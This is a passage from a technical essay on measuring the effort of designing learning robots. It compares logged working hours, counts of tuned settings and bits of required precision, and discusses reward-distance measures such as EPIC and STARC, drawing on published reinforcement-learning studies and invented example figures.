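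The theory of cheap control also takes the body as given. Montúfar and colleagues limited the six-legged robot's knees to between −15 and 25 degrees and its shoulders to 35 degrees either way. These limits help determine what the robot can do, and so how large its network has to be, but the count of 65 hidden units does not measure the work of choosing the limits. Langer and Ay likewise varied the length of the feelers without counting the choice of length as part of the controller's complexity.

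Leaving these parts out is reasonable if they belong to the baseline. But if Design B's designer had to develop an artificial muscle for the robot, the control effort could be low even though most of the work went into the muscle, and the analyst would have to measure that work separately.

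## Measuring hours of human work

Working hours are the most direct measure of design effort, but they also depend on who does the work and with what tools.

### Keeping a log

Each designer keeps a log from the first sketch until the robot reaches the pass mark, and enters every hour, including those spent on failed attempts, under body, sensors, priors or reward. Some work serves two parts. If Design B falls during a test walk, the designer might respond with a softer spring or a larger penalty for falling. One workable rule is to enter such time under whichever part the designer changes next. Like the order of the parts in a description length, the choice of rule affects only how the total is divided, but both designers have to follow the same one.

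The log should also record each designer's experience and tools. In the invented figures, Design A took 500 hours and Design B took 420. If Design B's designer works 19% faster than Design A's, that alone explains the difference. The analyst could ask the same people to design both robots, but what they learn from the first would speed up the second. Half should therefore start with the stiff-legged robot and half with the springy one.

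The analyst can then fix performance and compare hours, as the dispute about bodies requires, or fix hours and compare performance. If performance is fixed, some designers may never reach the pass mark, and leaving them out would make a difficult design look quick. If 7 of 10 designers finish within 600 hours, the analyst can still report the median time, though not the mean.

Fixing the hours is easier to organise. Some researchers fix the number of attempts instead. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) asked 14 robotics experts to write a reward for a simulated car and revise it as new traffic situations came up. The experts did four rounds with each of three methods for choosing the next situation. The rewards led to the fewest violations, such as collisions, when a program chose the situations expected to reveal most about what the expert wanted. But the study did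 not compare working time, and a situation that exposes a subtle fault might take longer to deal with than an ordinary one.

### Three ways to help a learner in 45 minutes

Rosenfeld, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning*, studied how well people could use three methods of speeding up Q-learning. This algorithm keeps a table in which each entry estimates the total discounted reward that will follow a particular action in a particular state. The plain version corrects one entry at a time, so a large table takes a long time to fill.

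With state abstraction, the designer writes a function that merges states, so that they share entries. A soccer player might consider only its distance from the opponent and the goal. With reward shaping, the designer adds small rewards for progress, such as moving towards the goal. With a similarity function, the designer gives any two state-action pairs a number σ between 0 and 1 for how similar their results should be. Whenever the program corrects one entry, it also changes the entries for similar pairs:

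change in a similar entry = α × σ × δ

Here α is the learning rate and δ is the error in the original prediction. If α is 0.1 and δ is 10, the original entry changes by 1 and an entry with a similarity of 0.5 changes by 0.5.

The experiment compares work on two of the four parts of a design, the priors (abstraction and similarity functions) and the reward (shaping).

The 51 participants were 48 computer science students and three experts. Sixteen students worked on a simple soccer game for which the researchers had supplied the shaping, so they compared only abstraction and similarities. The other 32 compared all three methods, half of them on Pursuit, in which two predators chase a prey around a grid, and half on the video game Mario. The students had up to 45 minutes for each method, in sessions a week apart and in varying order. They wrote only one function each time, and the researchers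 supplied the rest of the program. The aim was to beat plain Q-learning, either during training or at the end.

After each session, the students filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about how demanding a job feels. It has separate scales, from 0 to 100 in this study, for mental demand, time pressure, frustration and other kinds of load.

| Result | Abstraction | Reward shaping | Similarities |
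|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit: average moves to catch the prey during training (plain Q-learning: 144) | 132 | 45 | 110 |
| Pursuit: programs that beat plain Q-learning during training, out of 16 | 4 | 15 | 14 |
| Pursuit: mental demand | 60 | 44 | 71 |
| Pursuit: time pressure | 43 | 38 | 74 |
| Mario: flawed programs, out of 16 | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| Mario: frustration | 54 | 56 | 41 |
| Mario: how appropriate the method seemed, out of 10 | 6.4 | 4.7 | 8.3 |

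The ranking of the methods changed with the task. In soccer, all 16 students did better with similarities than with abstraction. Their programs won 68% of games during training with similarities and 43% with abstraction, compared with 61% for plain Q-learning. In Pursuit, shaping gave the best results and was the least mentally demanding. Most students simply rewarded the predators for moving towards the prey, which worked very well.

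No such simple idea worked in Mario, where an agent that runs towards the princess runs into enemies and falls into gaps. Of the 48 programs, 34 (71%) were flawed, meaning they did no better than plain Q-learning. The students still considered similarities the most appropriate and least frustrating method, although 13 of the 16 programs that used them were flawed. A low workload score therefore can't replace a pass mark, because people may fail with a method they find comfortable.

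Skill at one method was also only weakly related to skill at another. In Pursuit, the correlation between a student's results with similarities and with shaping was 0.22. If the same is true of robot design, matching two designers on general experience won't be enough to make them comparable, since somebody who is good at choosing springs may be slow at writing rewards.

### What three experts logged

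Because every student had the same time limit, their results don't show how long each method takes. To measure this, Rosenfeld and colleagues gave each of the three experts a different task with no time limit and asked him to record his time. The soccer expert spent about half an hour on each method and the Pursuit expert about three hours. The Mario expert spent two and a half hours on similarities and two hours on shaping. Combining shaping with similarities took the soccer and Mario experts only a few more minutes, and the Pursuit expert about an hour.

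The experts' programs all beat plain Q-learning in soccer and Pursuit. The Mario expert's times were far above the students' 45-minute limit, which supports Rosenfeld and colleagues' suspicion that the limit was too short for that game. Testing also took longer in Mario, up to half a minute per trial compared with a few seconds in Pursuit.

With one expert per task, nobody can separate the difficulty of the task from the speed of the expert. The Mario expert wrote his similarity function first and said that this experience made the shaping faster. The half-hour difference may therefore reflect the order of work more than the methods. For Pursuit and Mario, the experts took the state abstraction from earlier researchers, so the logs don't include the time needed to design one.

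Two experts found that extra work on shaping didn't help. The Pursuit expert tried about a dozen shaping functions, and the first was the best. The Mario expert's best was his first or second, and the later ones got worse. Those later hours count as design effort if the goal is the best possible reward, because a designer can't know that the first attempt is the best without trying others. If the goal is a pass mark, the log ends with the first reward that reaches it.

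### One environment at a time

A reward often has to work in several environments, and a change that corrects the robot's behaviour in one may make it worse in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, tested whether people work faster if they write a separate reward for each environment and let a program combine them.

The program treats each reward as evidence of what the person really wants. It assumes that people usually choose weights that produce good behaviour, but sometimes make mistakes:

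P(chosen weights | true weights) ∝ exp(β × true reward of the resulting movement)

A larger β means the program treats the person as more reliable. The program multiplies these probabilities across the environments to find which weights could plausibly be the true ones, and the robot then plans with their average.

Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 people on a grid world and 60 people on a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. The participants used sliders to adjust weights until the robot reproduced a movement they had seen. In one condition they set the weights for each environment separately, and in the other they looked for one set that worked in all of them.

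The researchers recorded the time taken and the regret, which is how much true reward the robot loses in new environments compared with the best it could have done. Working on one environment at a time took 51% less time on average and led to 70% less regret. Because the method was both faster and better, we don't need to decide how many minutes a given loss of quality is worth.

The saving in time was less reliable than the improvement in quality. In a further grid-world experiment with three, seven or nine environments instead of five, the difference in time was not significant, though regret was still lower overall. The participants were online workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, not roboticists. The researchers showed them how the robot should move, and deciding that may take a real designer much of the time.

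The method makes the specification longer. A person who sets four weights in each of five environments specifies 20 numbers instead of 4, and the specification must also describe the program that combines them. The participants still finished sooner with this method, so someone who measured work by counting settings would have wrongly concluded that it took more work.

A body might save hours of design work by allowing more rewards to succeed. In another of the grid-world experiments, Ratner and colleagues measured how many different rewards would produce the desired movement in each environment. The 80 participants spent less time on environments where more rewards worked. If a robot with springy legs walks properly under many different rewards, Design B's designer could find one sooner, which would partly explain why the reward took 40 hours instead of 300. This is only an inference, because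 the experiment varied the environments and not the body.

In the same experiment, when many rewards worked, the final reward led to more regret in new environments, because reproducing the movement revealed less about the true reward. By analogy, a springy robot with a carelessly designed reward might walk well on a level floor, and the fault in the reward might appear only when the robot had to climb a ramp.

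### Time spent judging rewards

Designers also spend time working out whether a reward expresses what somebody wants. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, developed a score to help with this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some examples of behaviour, and a program ranks the same examples by the reward they would earn. If there are no ties, the score is

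(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The score runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. In an example from the paper, a reward gives a car 10 points for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A plan with a 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash earns 4 points on average, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, but a person would probably rank it below. The three outcomes and the plan form six pairs, and the two rankings agree on the other five, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

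Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners then repeatedly chose which of two ready-made rewards would train better agents in the small world of food and water that Booth and colleagues used. They chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, 93% when they also saw the score, and 95% when they saw the score and a chart. Their average workload, on a seven-point scale, fell from 3.19 with the rewards alone to 1.96 with the score and 1.83 with the score and chart.

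On average, the practitioners took about half as long with the score as without it, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Individuals varied a great deal. Six spent longer without the score and chose worse. Three others chose perfectly without it, and did so in less time than they took with the score and chart.

The recorded times also leave out the work of ranking the 12 examples, as Muslimani and colleagues point out. The score would reduce total hours only if it saved more time on judging rewards than the ranking took. That is more likely when a designer uses the same ranking to judge many rewards.

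### Bodies and sensors

In all these experiments, the researchers fixed the body and sensors, and the participants worked on priors or rewards. Research on robot swarms comes closer to comparing entire methods of robot design. In 2014, Gianpiero Francesca, Mauro Birattari and colleagues compared human experts with automatic design methods on several tasks for a swarm of 20 small wheeled robots. The experts had a few hours for each task, and the automatic methods had a fixed number of simulations.

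Experts who could program the robots however they liked did worse than the best automatic method, but experts who had to build their programs from the same ready-made behaviours as that method did better than it. The restriction acted as a strong prior and improved what people could achieve in the available time. The comparison doesn't include the time already spent developing those behaviours. It also leaves out the work of designing a body or choosing sensors, because everyone used the same robots.

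None of the studies described here covers all four parts of a design. One likely reason is cost. Suppose designers' times for the same robot typically differ from the average by 200 hours (an invented standard deviation), and the true difference between Designs A and B is 80 hours. With separate groups of designers, the usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level gives the number needed in each group:

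2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (200/80)² = 98

Those 196 designers would work for about 90,000 hours in total. Having each person design both robots could greatly reduce the number of designers, but each would then have to work for about 920 hours. A test of reward shaping needs only 45 minutes from each person.

### Estimating hours from a finished design

If nobody logged the hours, an analyst could try to estimate them from the finished robot. Software engineers have done this for decades with COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model, which Barry Boehm published in 1981. In its simplest form, for a small team doing a familiar kind of project, the formula is

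effort in person-months = 2.4 × (thousands of lines of code)^1.05

A program of 10,000 lines should therefore take about 27 person-months. The exponent is greater than 1, so doubling the length of a program slightly more than doubles the work. Fuller versions adjust the result for factors such as the programmers' experience and how reliable the software has to be.

COCOMO II, a later version fitted to 161 completed projects, gave estimates within 30% of the actual effort about three quarters of the time. That may be accurate enough for planning a budget, but errors of this size could easily reverse the ranking of Design A and Design B, because Design B took only 16% fewer hours.

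Bazeghi, Mesa-Martinez and Renau developed a similar method for computer processors in 2005. They used regression to relate each component's design effort to features of the finished design, correcting for each team's productivity. The length of the hardware description code and the number of inputs to the logic blocks were good predictors of effort. Chip area, power consumption and clock frequency were poor predictors. A robot's weight or number of parts might be equally poor predictors of the effort needed to design it.

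An equivalent formula for robots might multiply the number of settings in each part by a typical number of hours per setting. Finding those typical numbers would require records of many finished robots, with the hours divided by part and the settings counted in the same way. Software and processor designs both consist largely of code, so their engineers can use lines of code as a common unit. The stiffness of a spring, the curve of a foot and the size of a penalty have no obvious common unit.

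The hours per setting differ even between the two invented robots. Body settings took 10 hours each in Design A and 12.5 in Design B, while reward settings took 15 hours each in Design A and 8 in Design B. Robot companies may have suitable timesheets, but published papers are unlikely to include this data, since Knox and colleagues found that papers on self-driving cars often left out even basic details of the learning problem.

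### Rewards written by language models

A language model that writes and revises rewards can reduce a designer's hours without shortening the reward. In the experiments in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the typical reward was a Python function that added up several weighted terms, and later rounds of revision mainly adjusted the weights. Human designers do much the same by trial and error. If a model found the 20 settings of Design A's reward in an afternoon, the designer would save most of the 300 hours, but anyone reproducing the reward would still need all 20 settings.

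The paper measures how much computing this process used. Most searches trained 40 policies, in five rounds of eight. The main results came from about 1,500 runs, which used roughly 200,000 calls to language models and 2.2 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that such models process. Each run therefore averaged about 130 calls and 1.5 million tokens. The paper also reports processor time, including about 2,200 hours on graphics processors for the two humanoid tasks, but it doesn't report how long people worked. The results therefore show that a model can do the revising, but not how many human hours this saves.

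One of the methods, CARD (2025), used about a tenth as much simulated practice as the others. It performed worse, but by less than the researchers expected from such a large difference. Much of the computing in the larger searches therefore brought little benefit. However, the extra computing might not noticeably increase the working hours of a designer who only has to start the search and wait.

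People still have to describe the task and check the result. The researchers found that some of their task descriptions were inaccurate, and that some camera angles hid the outcome that mattered. A model had already scored clips filmed from those angles, and nobody noticed the problem until people inspected the clips. The model was also least reliable when rating the best policies. On a scale from 0 to 1, its ratings of these policies differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for human raters.

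Errors in a reward function can be serious. In a simulated care task, a policy trained to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's official reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. The hours a designer spends finding such errors belong in the log under the reward, even if someone else wrote the reward function.

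Some systems from 2025 involve people more directly. REvolve ranks rewards by asking people to compare videos of the trained agents. A system for the racing game Gran Turismo uses models to choose the best agent, then asks a person to comment on it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested both systems but replaced the people with automatic scores or a language model, so its results don't show how much human time the original systems need.

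Anyone who logs hours for Designs A and B should therefore record which language model each designer used and include the time spent on prompts and checking. Hours logged in 2021 and 2026 are not directly comparable, because a reward that took weeks of manual tuning in 2021 might now take a designer much less time.

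## Counting tuned settings and how exactly each must be set

If nobody logged the hours, an analyst can still count the settings in the finished robots. Design A has 40 and Design B has 37 (both figures are invented). Counting is quick, but it can miss choices that somebody else made, such as those behind a bought spring or a default value. Some settings hardly matter, because the robot walks almost equally well at any reasonable value.

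If a designer tests a fixed list of N complete configurations and keeps the best, that choice supplies at most log₂ N bits of information about the design. Choosing among 1,000 candidates therefore supplies at most about 10 bits, even if each candidate contains 20 reward weights. Whoever wrote the list supplied the rest of the information. If the designer studies the results and writes a new list, both writing it and choosing from it add information.

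### Which settings need tuning

Researchers call the settings of a learning program hyperparameters, to distinguish them from the numbers that training adjusts. In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) counted 3 hyperparameters for Q-learning (1989), 16 for DQN (2013) and 41 for DreamerV3 (2023), excluding the layout of DreamerV3's neural networks. Designs A and B each have only 6 settings for the learning program, so if they use a modern algorithm, their designers must have left most of its hyperparameters at default values.

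A count of 41 doesn't tell a designer how many of the 41 to change for a new robot. Adkins and colleagues proposed two measures that come closer to this. Hyperparameter sensitivity is the improvement a designer gets from tuning the settings separately for each environment instead of using one compromise for all of them:

sensitivity = average of the best score in each environment − best average score with shared settings

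To make scores comparable across environments, each environment's results are rescaled so that the 5th percentile is 0 and the 95th is 1. In an invented example with two robots, one value of a setting scores 1.0 on the first robot and 0.4 on the second, while another value scores 0.5 and 0.9. Tuning the setting separately for each robot gives an average of 0.95, while using either value for both robots gives 0.7. The sensitivity is the difference, 0.25.

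The second measure, effective hyperparameter dimensionality, is the smallest number of settings the designer must tune for each environment to get 95% of the fully tuned score. The other settings keep their shared values.

Adkins and colleagues tested PPO, a common algorithm, on five simulated bodies, including the four-legged Ant, the one-legged Hopper and a two-legged walker. They tried five values for each of four hyperparameters and ran each of the 625 combinations 200 times on each body. They repeated this with six variants of PPO that rescale some of the numbers it uses. None of the variants both improved performance and reduced sensitivity to the hyperparameters, although such rescaling is supposed to make an algorithm easier to tune. Three of them improved performance but increased sensitivity, so part of their advantage depended on extra tuning.

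The variants also differed in how many settings mattered. Some reached nearly all of their possible performance when three of the four settings were tuned, while others kept improving almost in proportion to the number tuned.

Because the five environments differ mainly in the body, the results also show that priors may need adjusting when the body changes. For unmodified PPO, the best value of the setting that rewards the agent for acting unpredictably was 0.001 for Hopper and a hundred times larger, 0.1, for the two-legged walker.

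Both measures depend on which environments the analyst includes. Adkins and colleagues warn that adding easy environments, where any settings work, can make an algorithm look insensitive to its settings. The spacing of the tested values matters too. With only five values per setting, choosing the best one specifies at most 2.3 bits for each, or 9.3 bits for all four, even if the algorithm needs more exact values.

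Programs that tune hyperparameters automatically have settings of their own, so they don't necessarily remove the need for tuning. Adkins and colleagues suggest measuring whether these "hyper-hyperparameters" need less tuning than the settings they replace.

### Replacing reward terms with constraints

A longer specification can take less tuning. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, trained legged robots to follow speed commands over rough ground. The earlier studies they list used 6 to 14 reward terms, and their own comparison reward had 12. They report that tuning the weights of such terms often takes several months.

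Their new method has only three reward terms, for following the command, using little torque and moving smoothly. Eleven constraints replace the other terms. A constraint is a limit that the learned policy must stay within, such as the feet sliding at no more than 0.2 metres per second on average while touching the ground. The total number of terms and constraints rose from 12 to 14, but Kim and colleagues argue that the work decreased because a limit in metres or degrees is easier to choose than a weight with no physical meaning. The program can also read some limits, such as each motor's maximum torque, from the file that describes the robot.

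In one study, researchers trained controllers for seven simulated robots weighing 11 to 135 kilograms and tested two of the robots outdoors. They claimed that tuning a single reward coefficient was enough, because the only reward weight they changed between robots was the one for torque. But they also adjusted several constraints. Small robots needed lower limits for foot height, and the two-legged Atlas needed a different gait pattern and a looser limit on sliding. They chose the range for Atlas's hips by watching online videos of the real robot. A fair count of tuned settings would include all of these changes.

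Kim and colleagues also describe an example in which an engineer has to stop a simulated robot from touching the ground with its body, sliding its feet and using the wrong gait. With reward terms alone, this took nine rounds of training. The engineer tried weights of 1, 100 and 10,000 before the unwanted body contact stopped, and then had to find weights for the other two problems. With constraints, it took three rounds because each limit worked at the first attempt. This is a single illustration by the method's developers, and a luckier first guess at a weight would have reduced the nine rounds.

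Their main comparison is more informative about bodies. They tuned the 12-term reward for a robot called Raibo, then used it on Anymal C, which is twice as heavy and has differently shaped legs, with no change except an automatic correction for the robot's weight. Anymal C followed commands poorly because the new body changed the typical size of several reward terms, and therefore their balance. With constraints, most of Raibo's performance carried over. The reward weights that suited Raibo did not suit Anymal C, even though the number of terms was the same.

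### From a count to bits

The required precision of a setting expresses how exactly the designer has to choose it:

required precision = log₂ (plausible range / range that works)

The plausible range contains the values a designer would consider before testing anything, and the working range contains the values that let the robot reach the pass mark. If a spring's stiffness could plausibly be anything up to 8,000 newtons per metre and the robot walks with 3,000 to 4,000, the designer has to find the right eighth of the range, which takes 3 bits. A setting that works anywhere in its plausible range takes 0 bits.

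*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly recommends checking a single hyperparameter by plotting performance against its value. The setting is easy to choose if the curve is fairly flat over a wide range, but may be hard to choose if performance changes sharply within a narrow range. Required precision expresses the width of the good region as a number of bits.

The table applies this to the two walking robots, with an invented precision for each kind of setting.

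| Part (all figures invented) | Design A: settings × bits each | Design A: total bits | Design B: settings × bits each | Design B: total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body | 10 × 1 | 10 | 24 × 3 | 72 |
| Sensors | 4 × 1 | 4 | 2 × 1 | 2 |
| Priors (the learning program) | 6 × 2 | 12 | 6 × 2 | 12 |
| Reward | 20 × 2 | 40 | 5 × 1 | 5 |
| Total | 40 settings | 66 | 37 settings | 91 |

Design B has 3 fewer settings than Design A but needs 25 more bits of precision in total. When every setting took 8 bits, Design B's description was 24 bits shorter. The ranking changes because Design B's springs and feet only work within narrow limits, while Design A's stiff legs work with less precise settings. The 25-bit gap would almost disappear if each of Design B's body settings needed 2 bits instead of 3, because its total would then be 67 bits.

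These bits don't convert directly into hours. A 3-bit setting takes about eight random guesses on average. If the designer can check each setting while the others are still wrong, Design B takes about 230 guesses and Design A about 130. If the robot's performance doesn't improve until every setting is right, the numbers of guesses for each setting multiply instead of adding, and Design B takes about 2⁹¹ guesses, far more than anyone could test. Real design falls between these two cases, and designers also use theory and experience to avoid guessing at random.

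### The choice of plausible range

The number of bits depends on someone's judgement of which values are plausible. If the designer of the spring had considered values up to 16,000 newtons per metre, specifying its stiffness would take 4 bits instead of 3 for the same robot. An expert with a narrower plausible range would need fewer bits than a beginner.

The number of bits counted for a setting depends on the scale of its range as well as the limits. Suppose a reward weight could plausibly lie between 1 and 10,000 and works between 500 and 5,000. On a linear scale, the working values fill 45% of the range, so specifying the weight takes about 1.2 bits. But a designer who tries 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 is searching on a logarithmic scale, where the working values fill 25% of the range and specifying the weight takes 2 bits.

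This could explain part of the saving that Kim and colleagues report. An engineer who knows the size of a robot can guess a sensible foot height to within a few centimetres, but might have no idea whether a weight should be 1 or 10,000. If a constraint has a narrower range of plausible values than a weight, it needs less precision, even if the range of values that work is no wider.

An analyst should set the plausible ranges before seeing either finished robot, perhaps by asking several independent experts. Otherwise a supporter of one design could make the other look more demanding by widening its ranges.

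### Settings that depend on one another

Adding up the bits for separate settings is correct only if the right value of each doesn't depend on the others. In the example by Kim and colleagues, a new reward term for the correct gait made the feet slide faster, at 0.12 metres per second instead of 0.09, although the weight for sliding was unchanged. For settings that interact like this, the analyst needs the joint volume:

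joint precision = log₂ (volume of all plausible combinations / volume of the combinations that work)

Suppose a robot walks when its spring stiffness and its weight, each measured on a scale from 0 to 1, differ by less than 0.05. The plausible combinations form a square, and the ones that work form a narrow strip along its diagonal. The strip covers 9.75% of the square, so specifying the two settings together takes about 3.4 bits.

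An analyst who starts with a finished robot in the middle of the strip and varies one setting at a time finds that each setting works over only a tenth of its range. This suggests 3.3 bits each and 6.6 bits in total, nearly twice the correct figure. The correct figure is lower because the designer can choose almost any weight, provided that the stiffness then matches it.

The totals of 66 and 91 bits assume that the settings are independent. Since a body's dimensions usually affect one another, the true figure for Design B could be well below 91, perhaps low enough to reverse the ranking. An analyst couldn't measure the true figure by testing random designs, because at 66 bits only about one in 7 × 10¹⁹ would work. The analyst would have to measure small groups of settings together or extrapolate from partial successes. Extrapolation has the same weakness as the fitted curves that Boopathy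 and colleagues used for priors.

### When different rewards are equivalent

Reward settings raise another difficulty, because two rewards with very different numbers can have the same best policy. If a designer multiplies every weight by ten, each policy earns ten times as much and the ranking of policies stays the same. If all 20 of Design A's reward settings were weights, only their 19 independent ratios would affect which policy is best.

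A small change in a reward's value can also reverse the behaviour it encourages. For example, a reward of 0.01 points for each step forwards favours walking forwards. Lowering it by only 0.02, to −0.01, makes it favour walking backwards.

Potential-based shaping is a less obvious way of changing a reward without changing the best policy. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and adds

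γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from *s* to the next state *s′*. At the following step, *s′* is the starting state, so the formula subtracts Φ(*s′*). Discounting multiplies that subtraction by γ, and it cancels the γΦ(*s′*) from the step before. Over an endless run, all that remains is −Φ(first state), provided that the potentials stay within fixed limits. Every policy starting in that state gains or loses the same amount, however the robot moves.

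Designers often add hints without this protection. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 self-driving papers they reviewed used reward functions that encouraged ways of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, as well as good outcomes. One penalised changing lanes, which could discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian. Such hints can speed up learning while making the best policy worse.

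### The EPIC and STARC distances

To compare rewards properly, one has to remove the differences that don't matter before measuring the rest. Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced a distance for this, called EPIC, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). It doesn't require training a policy on either reward. The first step replaces each reward R with a standard version:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

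Here *a* is the action, the capital letters S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn at random, and E is the average over those draws. If somebody has added potential-based shaping to R, the shaping contributes to all four terms and cancels out. The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard versions and converts it to a distance:

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 if the standard versions rise and fall together perfectly, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are opposites. Changing the scale or adding a constant also leaves a correlation unchanged, and *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) counts both, along with shaping, as changes that preserve the best policy.

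EPIC draws the two states independently, so it may evaluate the reward for moving from one end of a room to the other in a single step. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that a learned reward can give inaccurate values for transitions so unlike its training data. The paper's distance, DARD, accounts for how the environment moves from state to state.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances between reward functions that also ignore how reward is divided among a step's possible outcomes, provided the average is unchanged. Suppose a step ends on a dry patch of floor half the time and on a wet patch otherwise. A reward of 2 for dry and 0 for wet has the same average as a reward of 1 for both, so it ranks policies in the same way. STARC removes this difference and those due to shaping, divides each reward function by its overall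 size, and measures the distance between the results.

The STARC distance between two rewards is 0 exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. It also limits how much can go wrong. Suppose R₂ scores policy π₂ at least as high as policy π₁. If J₁ is the total that a policy earns under the true reward R₁, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (highest J₁ − lowest J₁) × distance

where U is a constant. The left side is the regret, the true reward lost by switching from π₁ to π₂. Skalse and colleagues also proved a lower bound, so a large distance means that some such switch really does cause a substantial loss. They proved that EPIC lacks both guarantees when one measures regret relative to the range of J₁, although it does have a weaker upper bound.

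Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. In a more realistic test with a simulated arm, STARC ranked the rewards correctly, but its estimates were noisy. The estimated distance from the true reward was about 0.90 for a shaped copy, which should have been at 0, and about 1.71 for the true reward's opposite. Sampling error this large would make it hard to measure the range of weights that works for a real robot.

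To use either distance on Designs A and B, the analyst would need a true reward for walking to compare against. Knox and colleagues found no research on measuring how well a reward meets the interests of everyone it affects. The distance between Design A's reward and Design B's would also mean little, since Design A's reward covers knee and ankle motors that Design B doesn't have. The analyst would have to compare each reward with the true one on the body it was designed for. STARC depends on how the robot's actions change its state, so the same two rewards could be close for one body and far apart for another.

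### Small errors in inferred rewards

A designer can have a program infer the reward from examples of good behaviour instead of writing it, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. The program needs a model of how a person's wishes lead to behaviour, including how much the person discounts the future and how actions change the surroundings. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, used a STARC distance, which ranges from 0 to 1, to study what happens when this model is slightly wrong.

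One paper proves that if the assumed discount factor differs from the true one at all, nobody can guarantee that the inferred reward will be within 0.5 of the true reward, a distance the paper describes as very large. The same is true if the assumption about how actions change the surroundings is wrong.

Shaping explains the first result. Suppose the program assumes a discount factor γ₁ and the person's is γ₂. The program can't distinguish the true reward from one with γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) added, because at γ₁ both lead to the same behaviour. At γ₂, however, the addition equals harmless shaping plus an extra term, (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′), which is limited only by the size of the potential Φ. With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98 and a potential of 10,000, the extra term is 100, enough to outweigh a reward of a few points per step.

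Only one exact value of the discount factor works, so no finite number of bits is enough to guarantee a good result. But some settings need no precision at all. One example is the temperature parameter, which represents how consistently a person picks the better action in a common model of human choice. Skalse and Abate note that an error in this parameter does not harm the inferred reward. Counting settings would give both parameters the same score.

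These results concern guarantees that cover every possible reward, including rewards with implausibly large potentials. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of the problem, as long as the true reward remains among them. The results don't apply directly to a reward that a designer writes by hand, but a milder form of the same error can occur if the designer calculates a shaping term with one discount factor and trains the robot with another.

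### Rewards that suit one learning algorithm

EPIC and STARC compare what rewards favour in principle, but a real algorithm may never find the best policy. This is why the rewards that Booth and colleagues tested changed rank from one algorithm to another. They call this overfitting, the usual term for a program that fits its training examples too closely to work well on new ones. They also found overfitting when they watched experts design rewards for the same small world of food and water. The experts tended to judge how good each step was, although the algorithm maximises the total over many steps, so some of their rewards specified the wrong task.

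The range of reward weights that works therefore depends partly on the learning algorithm. If Design B's five reward settings need 1 bit each with PPO, they might need 3 bits each with another algorithm, which would raise its total from 91 to 101 bits. To find out, the analyst could measure the required precision with several algorithms and report the spread.

Knox and colleagues recommend that designers write the true reward and any shaping separately. Under their proposal, designers could tune the shaping based on a robot's behaviour, but would change the true reward only if the behaviour showed that this reward measures the outcome badly. Separating them adds to the specification, but a later designer who changes the algorithm can keep the true reward and retune only the shaping.

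### The narrow range of a passive walker

Bodies can also require high precision. The passive dynamic walker works only on certain slopes. In *The Simplest Walking Model*, Garcia, Chatterjee, Ruina and Coleman (1998) calculated how narrow the range is for a version with two straight legs, a heavy hip and tiny feet. After they expressed everything relative to leg length and hip weight, the slope was the only free number. The model had a stable, regular gait on slopes between 0 and about 0.015 radians (0.86 degrees). On slightly steeper slopes, it limped, repeating its movement only every two or more steps, and as the slope increased further, its steps became irregular.

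If a designer would consider slopes of up to 0.12 radians (about 7 degrees), the regular gait works over an eighth of the plausible range, so specifying the slope takes 3 bits. The figure comes from a calculation, not from tests of a physical machine, and walkers with other shapes tolerate different slopes. The slope is also a condition of the task rather than part of the body. Still, the example shows that a machine with no control program can depend on a number that somebody must set to within a degree.

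A designer could test the conservation claim for a particular robot by adding a motor at the hip and measuring how much the range of workable slopes, leg weights and foot shapes widens. The result would support the claim if all the precision saved in the body reappeared in the settings of the motor and its controller, and would count against it if the motor needed only 2 bits of tuning but saved 20 bits in the body.

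### How likely an error is and how much it costs

Required precision measures how likely a guessed setting is to be wrong, but not how much harm a wrong setting does. In an invented example, the curve of Design B's feet and the penalty for falling each need 3 bits, so a random guess at either has a seven in eight chance of being wrong. With the wrong curve, the robot stumbles in its first test and the designer spends an hour reshaping the feet. With the wrong penalty, the robot learns to throw itself across the finish line and breaks a hip, and the designer loses 100 hours. The expected loss from a single guess is therefore 0.875 hours for the feet and 87.5 hours for the penalty, even though both settings need the same precision.

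Real settings differ in the same way. In the example by Kim and colleagues, the engineer made the weight for sliding ten times too large, and the robot still walked, but its speed score fell from 0.92 to 0.78. In the grid that Adkins and colleagues tested, some combinations near the extremes made learning fail completely. With a strict enough pass mark, both cases would count equally as values that don't work.

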